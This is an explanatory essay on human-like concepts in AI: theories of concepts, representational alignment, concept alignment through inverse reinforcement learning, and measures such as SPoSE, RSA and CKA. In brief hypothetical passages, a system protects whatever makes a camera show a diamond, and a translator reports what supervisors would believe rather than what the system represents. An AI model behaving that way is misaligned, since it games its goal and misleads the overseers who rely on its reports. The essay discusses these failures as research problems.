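# Giving AI systems human-like concepts: representations, architectures and evidence

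## What would it mean for a model to share human concepts?

People sort things into concepts, mental categories such as "bird", "chair" or "promise", and use them to draw inferences. Someone who learns that the shape on the fence is a bird expects it to have feathers and, probably, to fly away. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what concepts are, and psychologists have spent the last fifty years measuring how people use them. Machine learning researchers now ask whether the internal states of artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, group things as people do, and whether engineers should try to make them do so. One practical reason to try is that a system that groups things as its users do might be easier for them to understand and instruct.

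A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. The list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, most of which have no obvious meaning. In an invented network with only two, the first number could measure how much a thing is like an animal and the second how well it flies, each out of ten. The robin would be at (8, 8), the bat at (8, 7), the penguin at (8, 2) and the aeroplane at (0, 8).

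This network represents the resemblance between a bat and a robin only through the distances between points. A researcher can compare those distances with a person's ratings of how different the same things are (the ratings here are also invented).

| Pair | Distance in the network | Difference as the person rates it |
|---|---|---|
| robin, bat | 1 | 5 |
| bat, penguin | 5 | 6 |
| robin, penguin | 6 | 2 |
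| robin, aeroplane | 8 | 8 |
| bat, aeroplane | 8.1 | 9 |
| penguin, aeroplane | 10 | 10 |

The two columns match on the aeroplane but differ on the animals. The network places the robin next to the bat, while the person places it next to the penguin, presumably because she has a concept of a bird and the network has no dimension for feathers.

### How human concepts are built

Cognitive scientists mostly take a concept to be a mental representation, a component of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) contrasts this view with one that treats concepts as abilities, so that having the concept "cat" means being able to tell cats from other things and to reason about them. The difference matters when deciding whether a machine has a concept. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can reasonably describe a chess program as thinking it good to bring the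 queen out early, even though no part of the program represents that rule. We would need to examine the program's play if concepts are abilities, but its internal workings if they are representations.

Researchers also disagree about what structure a concept has. On the classical view, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. "Bachelor", for example, means an unmarried man. But philosophers have produced very few definitions that other philosophers accept. They still have no agreed definition of "knowledge", sixty years after Edmund Gettier attacked the traditional one (justified true belief). Psychologists objected to the classical view because people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, an effect called typicality. People judge an apple a more typical fruit than a plum, and they are quicker to confirm that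 it is a fruit. A definition of "fruit" covers apples and plums equally, so it explains neither result.

On the prototype view, a thing falls under a concept when it has enough of the properties that members tend to have, with no single property required. Rosch and Mervis proposed in 1975 that the most typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with neighbouring ones, a pattern they called family resemblance. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin partly because it flies, as most birds do. But the view works best for quick judgements. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say that it is still a dog. The view also has difficulty with combined concepts. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, although they don't expect this of a typical pet or a typical fish.

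*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposed that people classify a new item by comparing it with the individual cases, or exemplars, that they remember, rather than with a prototype that summarizes the category. In the theory, each dimension on which two items differ contributes a factor between 0 and 1, and the similarity of the items is the product of these factors. One severe difference can therefore outweigh many resemblances, as it does between a mannequin and a person. The probability that someone puts an item in a category is the sum of its similarities to the remembered members of that category, divided by the sum of its similarities to all remembered exemplars.

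This leads to a different prediction from simply counting mismatches. Suppose a new item differs from one remembered member in one dimension and from another in three. Its summed similarity is *s* + *s*³, or 0.625 when *s* is 0.5. An item that differs from both members in two dimensions scores 2*s*², or 0.5. Both items have four mismatches in total, but the exemplar theory predicts that people will classify the first one better. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer found that their theory fitted people's choices better than theories that add up the evidence dimension by dimension, including prototype theory.

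The exemplar view also links judged similarity to vectors. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* defines the similarity of two items as e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between them in a psychological space. If *d* is the sum of the differences along each axis, the exponential turns that sum into a product, which gives Medin and Schaffer's multiplicative rule. Similarity therefore falls quickly as distance grows. With the invented coordinates above, the robin's similarity to the bat is 0.37 and its similarity to the penguin is about 0.002.

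On the theory view, a concept is like a term in a scientific theory and gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts. Even a child has a rough theory of biology in which hidden properties make something a dog. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no two people hold quite the same beliefs, so it is hard to see how any two people could share a concept. Anyone who accepts this view should therefore ask to what degree a machine shares human concepts.

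None of these accounts is generally accepted. Many philosophers now favour pluralism, the view that people use prototypes to sort things quickly and something more like a theory to make considered judgements. That seems the safest assumption to bring to AI. In practice, it means that a model could reproduce human typicality ratings exactly and still mistake a dog altered to look like a raccoon for a real raccoon.

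### Hierarchy and the basic level

Human concepts also form hierarchies. A kitchen chair is a chair, and a chair is a piece of furniture. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that one level of such a hierarchy, the basic level, comes first in perception and naming. They proposed that some attributes tend to occur together in the world, and that good categories group things that share them. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are.

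They made this precise with cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some attribute. Adding the cue validities of all a category's attributes gives a score for the category, which is not a probability because it can exceed 1. "Chair" scores higher than "furniture," because pieces of furniture have little in common, and higher than "kitchen chair," because nearly everything true of kitchen chairs is true of other chairs.

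To test the idea, they asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 kinds of object from nine taxonomies. Each student saw one set of nine names, and an attribute counted only if at least six of the twenty students who saw a name listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. After correction, "furniture" had no common attributes, its basic-level members (chair, table, lamp) had 7.0 on average, and narrower kinds such as "kitchen chair" had 7.8. For clothing, the figures were 2, 8.3 and 9.7. The pattern was less clear for vehicles, at 1, 11.7 and 16.8. It was clearer in descriptions of how people move when they use the objects. Furniture had one movement in common, compared with 11.7 at the basic level and 12.3 below it.

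For living things, the basic level was broader than Rosch and colleagues had expected. They had expected it to be "oak", "trout" and "sparrow", based on plant and animal names across languages. But their students listed 14 common attributes for "bird" and only two more for kinds such as the sparrow, so "bird" was the basic level for them. Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish expert would have answered differently. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts do. Within their own field, experts identified things at the narrower level as quickly as at the basic level and used the narrower names as often.

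Word meanings also differ between languages. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. Words for number and kinship had similar neighbours in meaning across languages, while words for natural kinds and common actions matched far less well. So a claim that a model has human-like concepts leaves open which humans' concepts they resemble, and for concepts of birds, the choice of humans may change the result.

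### Comparing relations instead of codes

The numbers in a network and the firing of cells in a brain have no common format, so nobody can compare them directly to check whether they are the same. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman found a way around this in 1970 by looking for a second-order isomorphism rather than a first-order resemblance between a thing and its representation. *Similarity to reference shapes as a basis for shape representation*, a paper on vision, defines second-order isomorphism as a correspondence between the similarities among shapes in the world and the similarities among their internal representations. The representation of a ball doesn't have to be round, as long as it is closer to the representation of an orange than to that of a ladder.

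The same test works between two minds, or between a mind and a machine. If the invented network's space is rotated by a quarter turn, the robin moves to (−8, 8), the bat to (−7, 8), the penguin to (−2, 8) and the aeroplane to (−8, 0). Every item has a new code, but all six distances between the items stay the same. Relations can also show which concept in one system corresponds to which in another. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a 2002 method by Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky that pairs the concepts of two systems from their positions alone, with no matches supplied in advance.

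Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' representations match. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers had been measuring it under different names, and Muttenthaler and colleagues propose a common description. In it, researchers choose some data, such as a set of pictures, and present them to two systems. They measure each system's response, optionally map the measurements into a more convenient space (an embedding), and apply an alignment function. Muttenthaler and colleagues write this function as δ(*v*, *w*). It takes the two embeddings and returns a single number, which is zero if they match perfectly and larger as they diverge.

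One of their examples involves no computer model. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys and people, and recorded the monkeys' brain activity with electrodes and the people's with scanners. They found that a region of the visual cortex had a similar pattern of distances in both species. Some studies only measure similarity. Others learn a mapping that brings two systems into a shared space, or alter one system until it resembles the other more closely. Most proposals for human-like AI take this last approach.

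The framework assumes that there are representations to compare. Some researchers deny this and locate intelligence in the continuous interaction between a creature and its surroundings. Muttenthaler and colleagues take a pragmatic approach and count an internal response as a representation if it functions as one in the system's behaviour.

### Content, organisation and process

"Human-like" can refer to the content of a model's concepts, meaning what they pick out. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs, so it used the human word for a different concept. Proposals that give a model an explicit list of human-named concepts are meant to make the content human-like.

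Sharing human concepts can also mean organising them as people do, with the same views of which concepts are similar, which contain others, and which members are typical. The invented network fails here because it groups the robin with the bat. Training a model on people's similarity judgements is an attempt to correct how it organises concepts.

A system can also resemble a mind in how it processes information. Some designers want separate parts for memory, perception and planning that pass information among themselves roughly as the faculties of a mind do. Such a design implies little about the system's concepts. A chess program may have one routine that reads the board, another that stores past games and a third that plans ahead, and still have no concept of a wolf.

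Content and organisation are harder to separate, and how far they can be separated depends on the theory of concepts. If a concept gets its meaning from its place among other concepts, as on the theory view, two systems whose concepts are organised similarly enough also share content. Conceptual atomists such as Jerry Fodor hold instead that a concept's content comes from its connection to things in the world, so two systems could match in every relation among their concepts and still be about different things. A puzzle about colour that goes back to John Locke suggests how. Suppose someone's colour experiences are all shifted the same distance round the colour circle. Orange still lies between red and yellow for her, and all her similarity judgements agree with everyone else's, so no comparison of distances would reveal the shift. Most experiments avoid the problem by showing both systems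 the same pictures or words, which establishes in advance which items correspond. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it doesn't settle whether matching organisation is enough for shared content.

### Giving the same answers, having the same values

A model can give the same answers as people without sharing their concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate this with two standard methods for sorting a list, bubblesort and quicksort. Bubblesort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, while quicksort splits the list around a chosen item and then sorts each part. Someone who saw only the sorted lists could not tell which method had produced them.

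The invented network's output depends on its representation and on a rule that reads an answer off the representation. If the rule is "it flies if the second number is above 5", the network agrees with the person about all four items, although it arranges the animals quite differently from her. With a threshold of 7.5, the network no longer counts the bat as flying, even though its representation has not changed. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that aligned representations are neither "a prerequisite for aligned outputs" nor a guarantee of them.

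They add that each constrains the other, which matters at least as much. Suppose the same network has to identify which items are birds. The bat's point lies on the line between the robin's and the penguin's, so any single straight boundary that puts both birds on one side puts the bat there too. The network needs a more complicated rule or a new dimension, and training it to name birds would tend to produce one or the other. Representations affect which answers are easy to learn, and learning those answers changes the representations. A matching representation is therefore evidence about how a model will behave on questions it hasn't been asked, but fairly weak evidence unless one also knows the rule that turns it into answers.

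Sharing people's concepts does not guarantee sharing their values. Two people can agree about what a promise is, even in borderline cases, though only one of them keeps promises. Value alignment, in which an AI system pursues what people want or ought to want, therefore requires more than shared concepts, even if Rane and colleagues are right that the concepts have to come first. Researchers usually test for value alignment by watching what a model does, but Muttenthaler and colleagues object that good behaviour under evaluation cannot show whether a model will stay aligned or only appears aligned during the test. They think human-like representations might help, at least as groundwork for more targeted interventions.

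## Why might AI alignment need shared concepts?

People state their values using concepts. An instruction to protect patients' rights or improve their well-being guides a system only if it can identify rights and well-being roughly as people do. A system that sorts things differently can learn the wrong value even from evidence without mistakes. Suppose doctors give it a thousand accurate patient reports, each correctly labelled to show whether the patient was doing well, and the patients doing well were exactly those who reported no pain. A system with a concept of reported pain but none of well-being would agree with the doctors about every patient, but might then recommend heavy doses of painkillers for everyone.

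In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues connect this difficulty to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a temporal stage of a rabbit, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. Two people who share a language seldom have this trouble with a word like "apple", because both have held, bitten and tasted apples. An AI system may use the word fluently without sharing their concept. Rane and colleagues cite an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because, they say, the car had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk.

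### Copying the way people form concepts

In a 2015 workshop paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, Kaj Sotala, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way for AI systems to learn human-like concepts. According to the abstract, an autonomous system may need to act on concepts such as well-being and rights, even though nobody can give them an explicit formal definition. Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. If it does, engineers might build a system that uses similar ones and so learns similar concepts.

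A reader of an early version of the abstract asked how anyone could specify a concept that nobody can define. In the discussion under *My new paper concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, another reader answered that one can teach someone about the moon by describing it precisely or by pointing at it. Sotala said that this was basically what he meant. The engineers would build a system that could learn the concept, without having to write down necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

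Sotala's essay *Concept Safety* (2015) applies the idea to a safety rule. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had considered confining an AI with the rule "stay within this lead box here", but saw that the box would be hard to define rigorously. They also considered telling the system which behaviour was good or bad and letting it work out the concept, but worried that it would generalise differently from a person because it would lack the genetic design that people share. A child's concept of sharing, for example, draws partly on an inherited disposition to return favours. Sotala replied that people's judgements about what counts as leaving the box reflect how they see the world, and that a suitable learning algorithm might recover this view from those judgements. He also suggested that human and machine learners might converge on similar concepts anyway.

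The abstract lists four major challenges for the proposal. Human thought is embodied, so a system that has never been hungry or tired may lack part of what people understand by well-being. Human thought also contains evolutionary vestiges, habits that helped distant ancestors and that an engineer would otherwise have no reason to copy. Concepts are also social. People settle what counts as a right partly by arguing about it, so a system that copied one brain's learning mechanisms might still miss the concept. Finally, engineers need a way to compare a machine's concepts with a person's to tell whether the method has worked. These problems are worst for the concepts that motivated the proposal, such as "well-being" and "rights", which a system could fail to learn even if it learned "chair" much as people do.

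### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) put the argument in mathematical form, starting from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards for its actions and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse method infers the rewards that would explain someone's behaviour. For instance, an observer who sees a person avoid spinach at home can infer that the person dislikes it and predict what they will order in a restaurant.

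The observer needs a model of the task, *T*, which gives the probability of each outcome for every action in every situation. For each candidate reward function *R*, the observer works out how someone who wanted *R* and planned with *T* would act, allowing for some random error. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions the person actually took gives the likelihood of the whole path, ζ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of *R*:

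P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T*) · P(*R*)

But people rarely plan with every detail of a task in mind. They use a simplified model of it, which Rane and colleagues call a construal and write as *T̃*. Someone waiting to cross a road may be standing in a bike lane that she hasn't noticed. An observer who assumes that she knows about the lane could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. The observer should therefore infer the reward and the construal together:

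P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) · P(*R*, *T̃*)

In their main example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, and goes to the bakery whenever she thinks she can reach it. But if the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can only enter through a building, and she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast-food restaurant instead.

Some invented numbers show how this misleads an observer. Suppose Alice makes three trips in different parts of the city. On one, the bakery is on the street and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard and she buys fast food. Suppose also that people go to the place they prefer nine times out of ten when they think both are accessible, and always buy fast food when they think it is the only choice.

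| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Street trip | Two courtyard trips | All three trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bakery | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
| bakery | no | 0.9 | 1 × 1 | 0.9 |
| fast food | yes | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.081 |
| fast food | no | 0.1 | 1 × 1 | 0.1 |

An observer who assumes Alice knows about the buildings compares only the two "yes" rows, and concludes with 90% confidence that she prefers fast food. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely concludes with 83% confidence that she prefers the bakery. Without the street trip, the second observer would be only 36% confident that she prefers the bakery. An observer who infers construals as well as rewards has more explanations to consider, and so needs more varied evidence to choose among them.

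Rane and colleagues ran this comparison on three small grid mazes. Blocks of three squares by three represented buildings, and squares within them, called notches, were passages. Each simulated walker preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one, and either knew about the notches or treated every block as solid, which made four kinds of walker and twelve paths. Both methods did about equally well on walkers who knew about the notches. The walker who preferred pink but didn't know about the notches reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

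### How large the error can be

To show how much could be at stake, Rane and colleagues take a formula from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), by Luca Viano and colleagues. It compares two plans of action, one that the observer infers by taking the construal into account and one that it infers by assuming *T*. On the real task, the total rewards of the two plans differ by at most

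γ · *R*max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

Here *R*max is the size of the largest reward in a single step, and γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. The mismatch is the total disagreement between *T* and *T̃* about an action's outcomes, for the action on which they disagree most. Suppose a door always opens, but Alice thinks it opens 99% of the time. Her probabilities are off by 0.01 for getting through and 0.01 for being stopped, so the mismatch is 0.02. With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the formula multiplies the mismatch by 90, so the gap is at most 1.8.

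Total rewards in such a task lie between −10 and 10, so no two plans can differ by more than 20.

| Alice's estimate of how often the door opens | Mismatch | Bound on the gap | Largest gap possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02 | 1.8 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 18 | 20 |
| 0% | 2 | 180 | 20 |

The bound is informative in the first row and barely informative in the second. It rules nothing out in the last row, the bakery example, where Alice believes that an unlocked building is locked. The bound gets weaker for people who plan further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mismatch of just over 0.02 makes the bound larger than the largest possible gap.

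Rane and colleagues describe the bound as tight and conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. Viano and colleagues give an example in which the standard method's loss is proportional to the mismatch, but a version designed to tolerate mismatch loses nothing in the same example if its settings are right. An upper limit on harm also doesn't show how much harm usually occurs. The mazes provide some evidence of that, but only for a case that Rane and colleagues designed to bring the problem out.

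### What the experiment with people adds

Rane and colleagues then gave the same task to 100 people, who watched replays of the walkers' paths and answered two true-or-false questions about each walker: whether the walker knew that notches were passable, and whether they preferred pink to yellow. For three of the four kinds of walker, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preferred goal. For the walker who preferred pink but didn't know about the notches, 70% did. That is well above chance, but the other 30% made the same mistake as the standard method.

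Participants' judgements of preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the reported significance levels (*p* = 0.029 and 0.242) are what one would get from only four data points, one for each kind of walker. The instructions also told participants that notches can be hard to see, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to them. So the experiment shows that people can reason about another person's construal when someone suggests it, but not how often they think of doing so themselves. The joint method had similar help, because its designers specified in advance which feature a walker might miss. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard-coded model would be inadequate for real situations, which have countless features.

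Even taken at face value, these results support a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The successful observer models Alice's construal but doesn't adopt it. It must itself represent the building as unlocked to show her the way to the bakery, so an assistant that thought about the city exactly as Alice does couldn't help her here.

Alice's mistake is also small compared with other conceptual differences. She presumably has the concept of an unlocked building and hasn't noticed that this building is unlocked. In the bakery model, she and the observer divide the world into the same situations and differ only about what leads to what. A difference in the categories themselves would be harder to handle. Rane and colleagues describe young children who watch an adult pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and still believe the tall glass holds more. A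 child who has no concept of volume apart from height may disagree with an adult about a fair share of juice, even though both want equal shares. The model has no direct way to represent this disagreement.

Even with a shared model of the world, an observer may infer the wrong values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who judge a situation partly by what it leads to. Someone might prefer a full tank of petrol to an empty one because it will get her home. A system that thought she valued petrol for itself might keep filling tanks, even if it understood petrol and tanks exactly as she does. The paper proves that, in a simple example, standard reward learning from such judgements leads to what it calls severe misalignment, and that even a slight confusion of means with ends can be enough to cause it. A system therefore has to know whether a person values something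 for itself or for what it leads to, as well as which concepts she uses.

### Finding the diamond

Even when designers know what they want a system to do, they still have to state that goal to the system. AI safety researchers call this difficulty the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of things and categories a system uses to model the world. Suppose engineers want a system to guard a diamond. If they wrote its world-model by hand, they could include a variable for the diamond's location and use it to state the goal. But if the system learns its own world-model, that model consists of unlabelled numbers, and the engineers must find out which of them, if any, represent the diamond.

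Chemistry defines a diamond as a lattice in which each carbon atom bonds to four others, but the system may have no variables for "carbon atom" or "bond" either. Developers could instead train it on examples, but it might learn to protect whatever makes the camera show a diamond. That goal would fit every ordinary example but fail if a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. "Person" is even harder to specify, because people have no agreed definition and already dispute borderline cases.

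New situations also expose gaps in human concepts. An old legal maxim held that whoever owns land owns everything above it, and aeroplanes forced courts to decide how high this ownership went. Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he discusses it, including whether there is only one way to extend a concept to new cases. A system that shared the landowners' concept perfectly in 1900 would have been as uncertain about aeroplanes as they were, and might have settled the question differently from the courts.

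Human-like concepts would help with ontology identification because engineers could look for counterparts in the system for the concepts in its goal. But engineers need reliable counterparts only for those concepts. If the goal were about diamonds, an internal pattern that tracked diamonds accurately would be enough, even if the system represented everything else in a way no person would recognise.

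The case for sharing a wider range of concepts is stronger when people want to inspect a system's reasoning. If a system plans with concepts that its supervisors lack, they may be unable to follow the plan even when they can see every step. Rane and colleagues want people and AI systems to communicate as well as people do with one another, and expect fewer strange mistakes as a result. They recognise that strangeness can also be valuable, as when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players with a move that he said no human would have made. They welcome this in a system built for discovery but not in a self-driving car. So the case for giving a system human concepts depends partly on how much of its usefulness comes from departing from them.

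### Would a translation do as well?

An AI system might keep its own concepts and translate between them and human ones. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) proposes a map from one system's representation of the state of the world to another's, and a second map, built on the first, between their values. The paper argues that training a system's values without the first map forces labels onto representations that the receiving system can't process. On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rank highly, works where the representations already match well enough. This is plausible, but hard to test without measuring the match separately from the success of the training. Rane and colleagues point out that such feedback acts on a model's behaviour, and nobody knows exactly how it affects the model's concepts.

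A translation can succeed only if the system's representation preserves the distinctions that people make. The invented network with two dimensions put the bat next to the robin but not at the same point, so a complicated enough rule could still separate birds from bats. No rule could separate them if the two points were the same. This is also why translation can work in only one direction. An adult who notices both height and volume can predict which glass a young child will call fuller, but a child who notices only height can't predict the adult's answer.

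An AI system that makes finer distinctions than people do could, in principle, translate their instructions into its own terms. Translating its plans for human supervisors could be harder, because some of its distinctions might have no human equivalent and would have to be explained at length or left out. Rane and colleagues compare Aristotelian and Newtonian physicists, who both use the word "motion" but mean such different things by it that neither can assess the other's claims in his own terms. Historians can still explain Aristotle's physics to modern readers, but they need several pages, and a supervisor may have to approve a plan in seconds.

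Sotala describes some evidence that translations can extend beyond the examples used to build them. Researchers trained a system to place English and Chinese words in a shared space, with known translations close together. Other pairs with the same meaning also ended up close together, although the system had not been told that they matched. He suggests trying something similar with a person's brain activity and an AI system's internal activity. Brain activity is at least partly similar between people. In an experiment by Svetlana Shinkareva and colleagues, a program learned to tell tools from dwellings using brain scans of people reading words. For 8 of 12 participants, it could then reliably do the same from scans of them looking at drawings, even though it had been trained only on other people's scans. Both results are encouraging, but they concern languages that describe the same world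 and brains of the same species.

A translation would also need updating. In the comments on his essay, Sotala considers a suggestion from a reader, jacob_cannell, to train a language module that reports an AI's thoughts. Sotala points out that the AI's concepts would keep changing as it learned, so the module would need retraining, but its trainers wouldn't know for certain what the new concepts meant and would have no fully reliable examples to use. The reader proposed training the module and the rest of the system together, so that each adapted to the other. This might keep the reports fluent, but somebody would still have to check that they were accurate.

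That check is difficult because people can correct a translator only in cases they understand. A translator trained on their corrections might learn to report what a person would believe instead of what the system represents. In the diamond example, it would report that the diamond was safe whenever the camera picture looked normal. Training a system to have human-like concepts leaves a similar difficulty, since its concepts could match people's on every tested example and differ on the next one. This training would be safer than using a translator only if the match carried over to new examples more reliably than the translator's accuracy did.

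## How can a match between human and machine representations be measured?

To compare a model's concepts with people's, researchers first need a record of how people group things. One way to get it is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. This amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The task avoids a problem with similarity ratings, where one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

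When people choose the two most similar objects out of three, whether they pair two particular objects depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine. If the other two objects are a lipstick and a rock, people could pair the tomato with the lipstick, because both are red, or with the rock, because people can throw both. Showing each pair with many different third objects gives a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on any single context.

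The largest collection of these judgements uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects and 26,107 photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people recruited online. The objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the judgements cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers have to estimate the rest with a model of how people choose.

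### From similarities to choices

The usual model is a softmax, a formula that turns similarities into probabilities. If *s*(*ab*) is the similarity of objects *a* and *b*, the probability that a person picks *c* as the odd one out is

P(*c*) = e^(*s*(*ab*)/*T*) / [e^(*s*(*ab*)/*T*) + e^(*s*(*ac*)/*T*) + e^(*s*(*bc*)/*T*)]

*T* is the temperature, which sets how random the choices are. Suppose *s*(*ab*) is 2, *s*(*ac*) is 1, *s*(*bc*) is 0 and *T* is 1. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A person therefore picks *c* with probability 0.67, *b* with probability 0.24 and *a* with probability 0.09. Halving the temperature raises the probability of *c* to 0.87, and doubling the temperature lowers it to 0.51. Only the differences between similarities matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave every probability the same.

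For a neural network, the similarity of two objects is usually the dot product of their vectors. To calculate it, one multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. The network's predicted choice is the object left out of the most similar pair.

No model can predict every human answer, because people disagree. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could be expected to reach given this disagreement. To estimate it for THINGS, researchers showed each of 1,000 triplets to about 30 people and checked how often each person's answer matched the most common answer among the others. If 20 of 30 people choose the rock and 10 choose the lipstick, only the 20 match, so the triplet scores 67%. The average over all the triplets was 67.8%. Random guessing would score 33.3%, so useful scores on this task fall between about one third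 and two thirds.

Hebart and colleagues found that people shown the same triplet twice gave the same answer 86% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, much of the disagreement seems to be between people with fairly stable opinions, so "noise" is a slightly misleading word for it.

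### Turning judgements into dimensions

Zheng and colleagues developed a method called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) that works backwards from choices to vectors. It gives every object a list of numbers, random at first, and adjusts them until the softmax formula fits people's answers. As *VICE* (2022), a paper on a related method, sets it out, the procedure looks for the table of numbers *X* that minimises

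−log P(judgements | *X*) + λ · (sum of all the numbers in *X*)

No number may be negative, so each one can stand for how much of a property an object has, and properties can't cancel one another out. The second term penalises large numbers and pushes most of the numbers to zero. Zheng and colleagues chose its strength, λ, by testing on judgements they had set aside. They started with 90 dimensions, and 49 were left after fitting. A typical object had a value above zero on only 14 of those 49.

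People can name most of these dimensions, for example as "animal-related" or "colourful". The full set of 4.70 million judgements produced 66 dimensions, partly because some mixed dimensions, such as a blend of "plant-related" and "green", split in two. Accuracy on random triplets stayed at about 64% with the additional judgements, but predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles improved in seven of the eight datasets that Hebart and colleagues checked. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses a different procedure and reaches 63.97% accuracy, close to SPoSE's 64.12%.

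Some researchers now treat the dimensions SPoSE produces as the ground truth about human concepts. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses SPoSE to establish what it calls a "ground-truth human semantic space", and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) describes the dimensions as that latent structure. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the dimensions summarise one kind of judgement about photographs and depend somewhat on chance. When Zheng and colleagues ran SPoSE again from different random starting points, only about 39 of some 49 dimensions had a close match in any two runs. The dimensions also predicted people's typicality ratings slightly less well than vectors derived from text did, with a median correlation of 0.545 compared with 0.555. SPoSE describes well how people answer odd-one-out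 questions, but a model could match it closely and still differ from people on other tests of their concepts.

### Four measures of similarity

Researchers compare representations in several ways, which differ in what they count as a difference.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of items in each system and correlates the two lists. For example, it can compare the invented network described earlier, which places a robin next to a bat, with the person who places the robin next to a penguin. Their six distances have a correlation of 0.64, or 0.83 by rank order. These scores are fairly high, even though the network has no concept of a bird, because half of the pairs include the aeroplane, on which the network and the person agree. An RSA score therefore depends heavily on which items the researcher chose.

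Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead of distances. One first shifts each system's points so that their average is zero, then makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of items. If *K* and *L* are the tables for the two systems, the simplest version is

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

This is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 if the two systems' dimensions are completely uncorrelated.

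Procrustes alignment rotates one set of points, and reflects it if necessary, to bring it as close as possible to the other set. The score is the remaining distance. Researchers usually centre both sets and scale them to the same size beforehand. The method needs coordinates for both systems, so researchers must first turn people's judgements into coordinates with a method such as SPoSE.

A linear probe is more flexible because it can stretch, shrink or discard dimensions of the model's representation. It uses a matrix of weights, *W*, to replace each number in the representation with a weighted sum of all the numbers. Researchers fit the weights to some of people's judgements and test the result on other judgements.

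| Change to the model's representation | RSA | CKA | Procrustes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotate all the points | same score | same score | same score | same score |
| double every distance | same score | same score | same score, after rescaling | same score, or nearly |
| stretch one dimension | score changes | score changes | score changes | same score, or nearly |
| add an irrelevant dimension | score changes | score changes | score changes | same score, or nearly |

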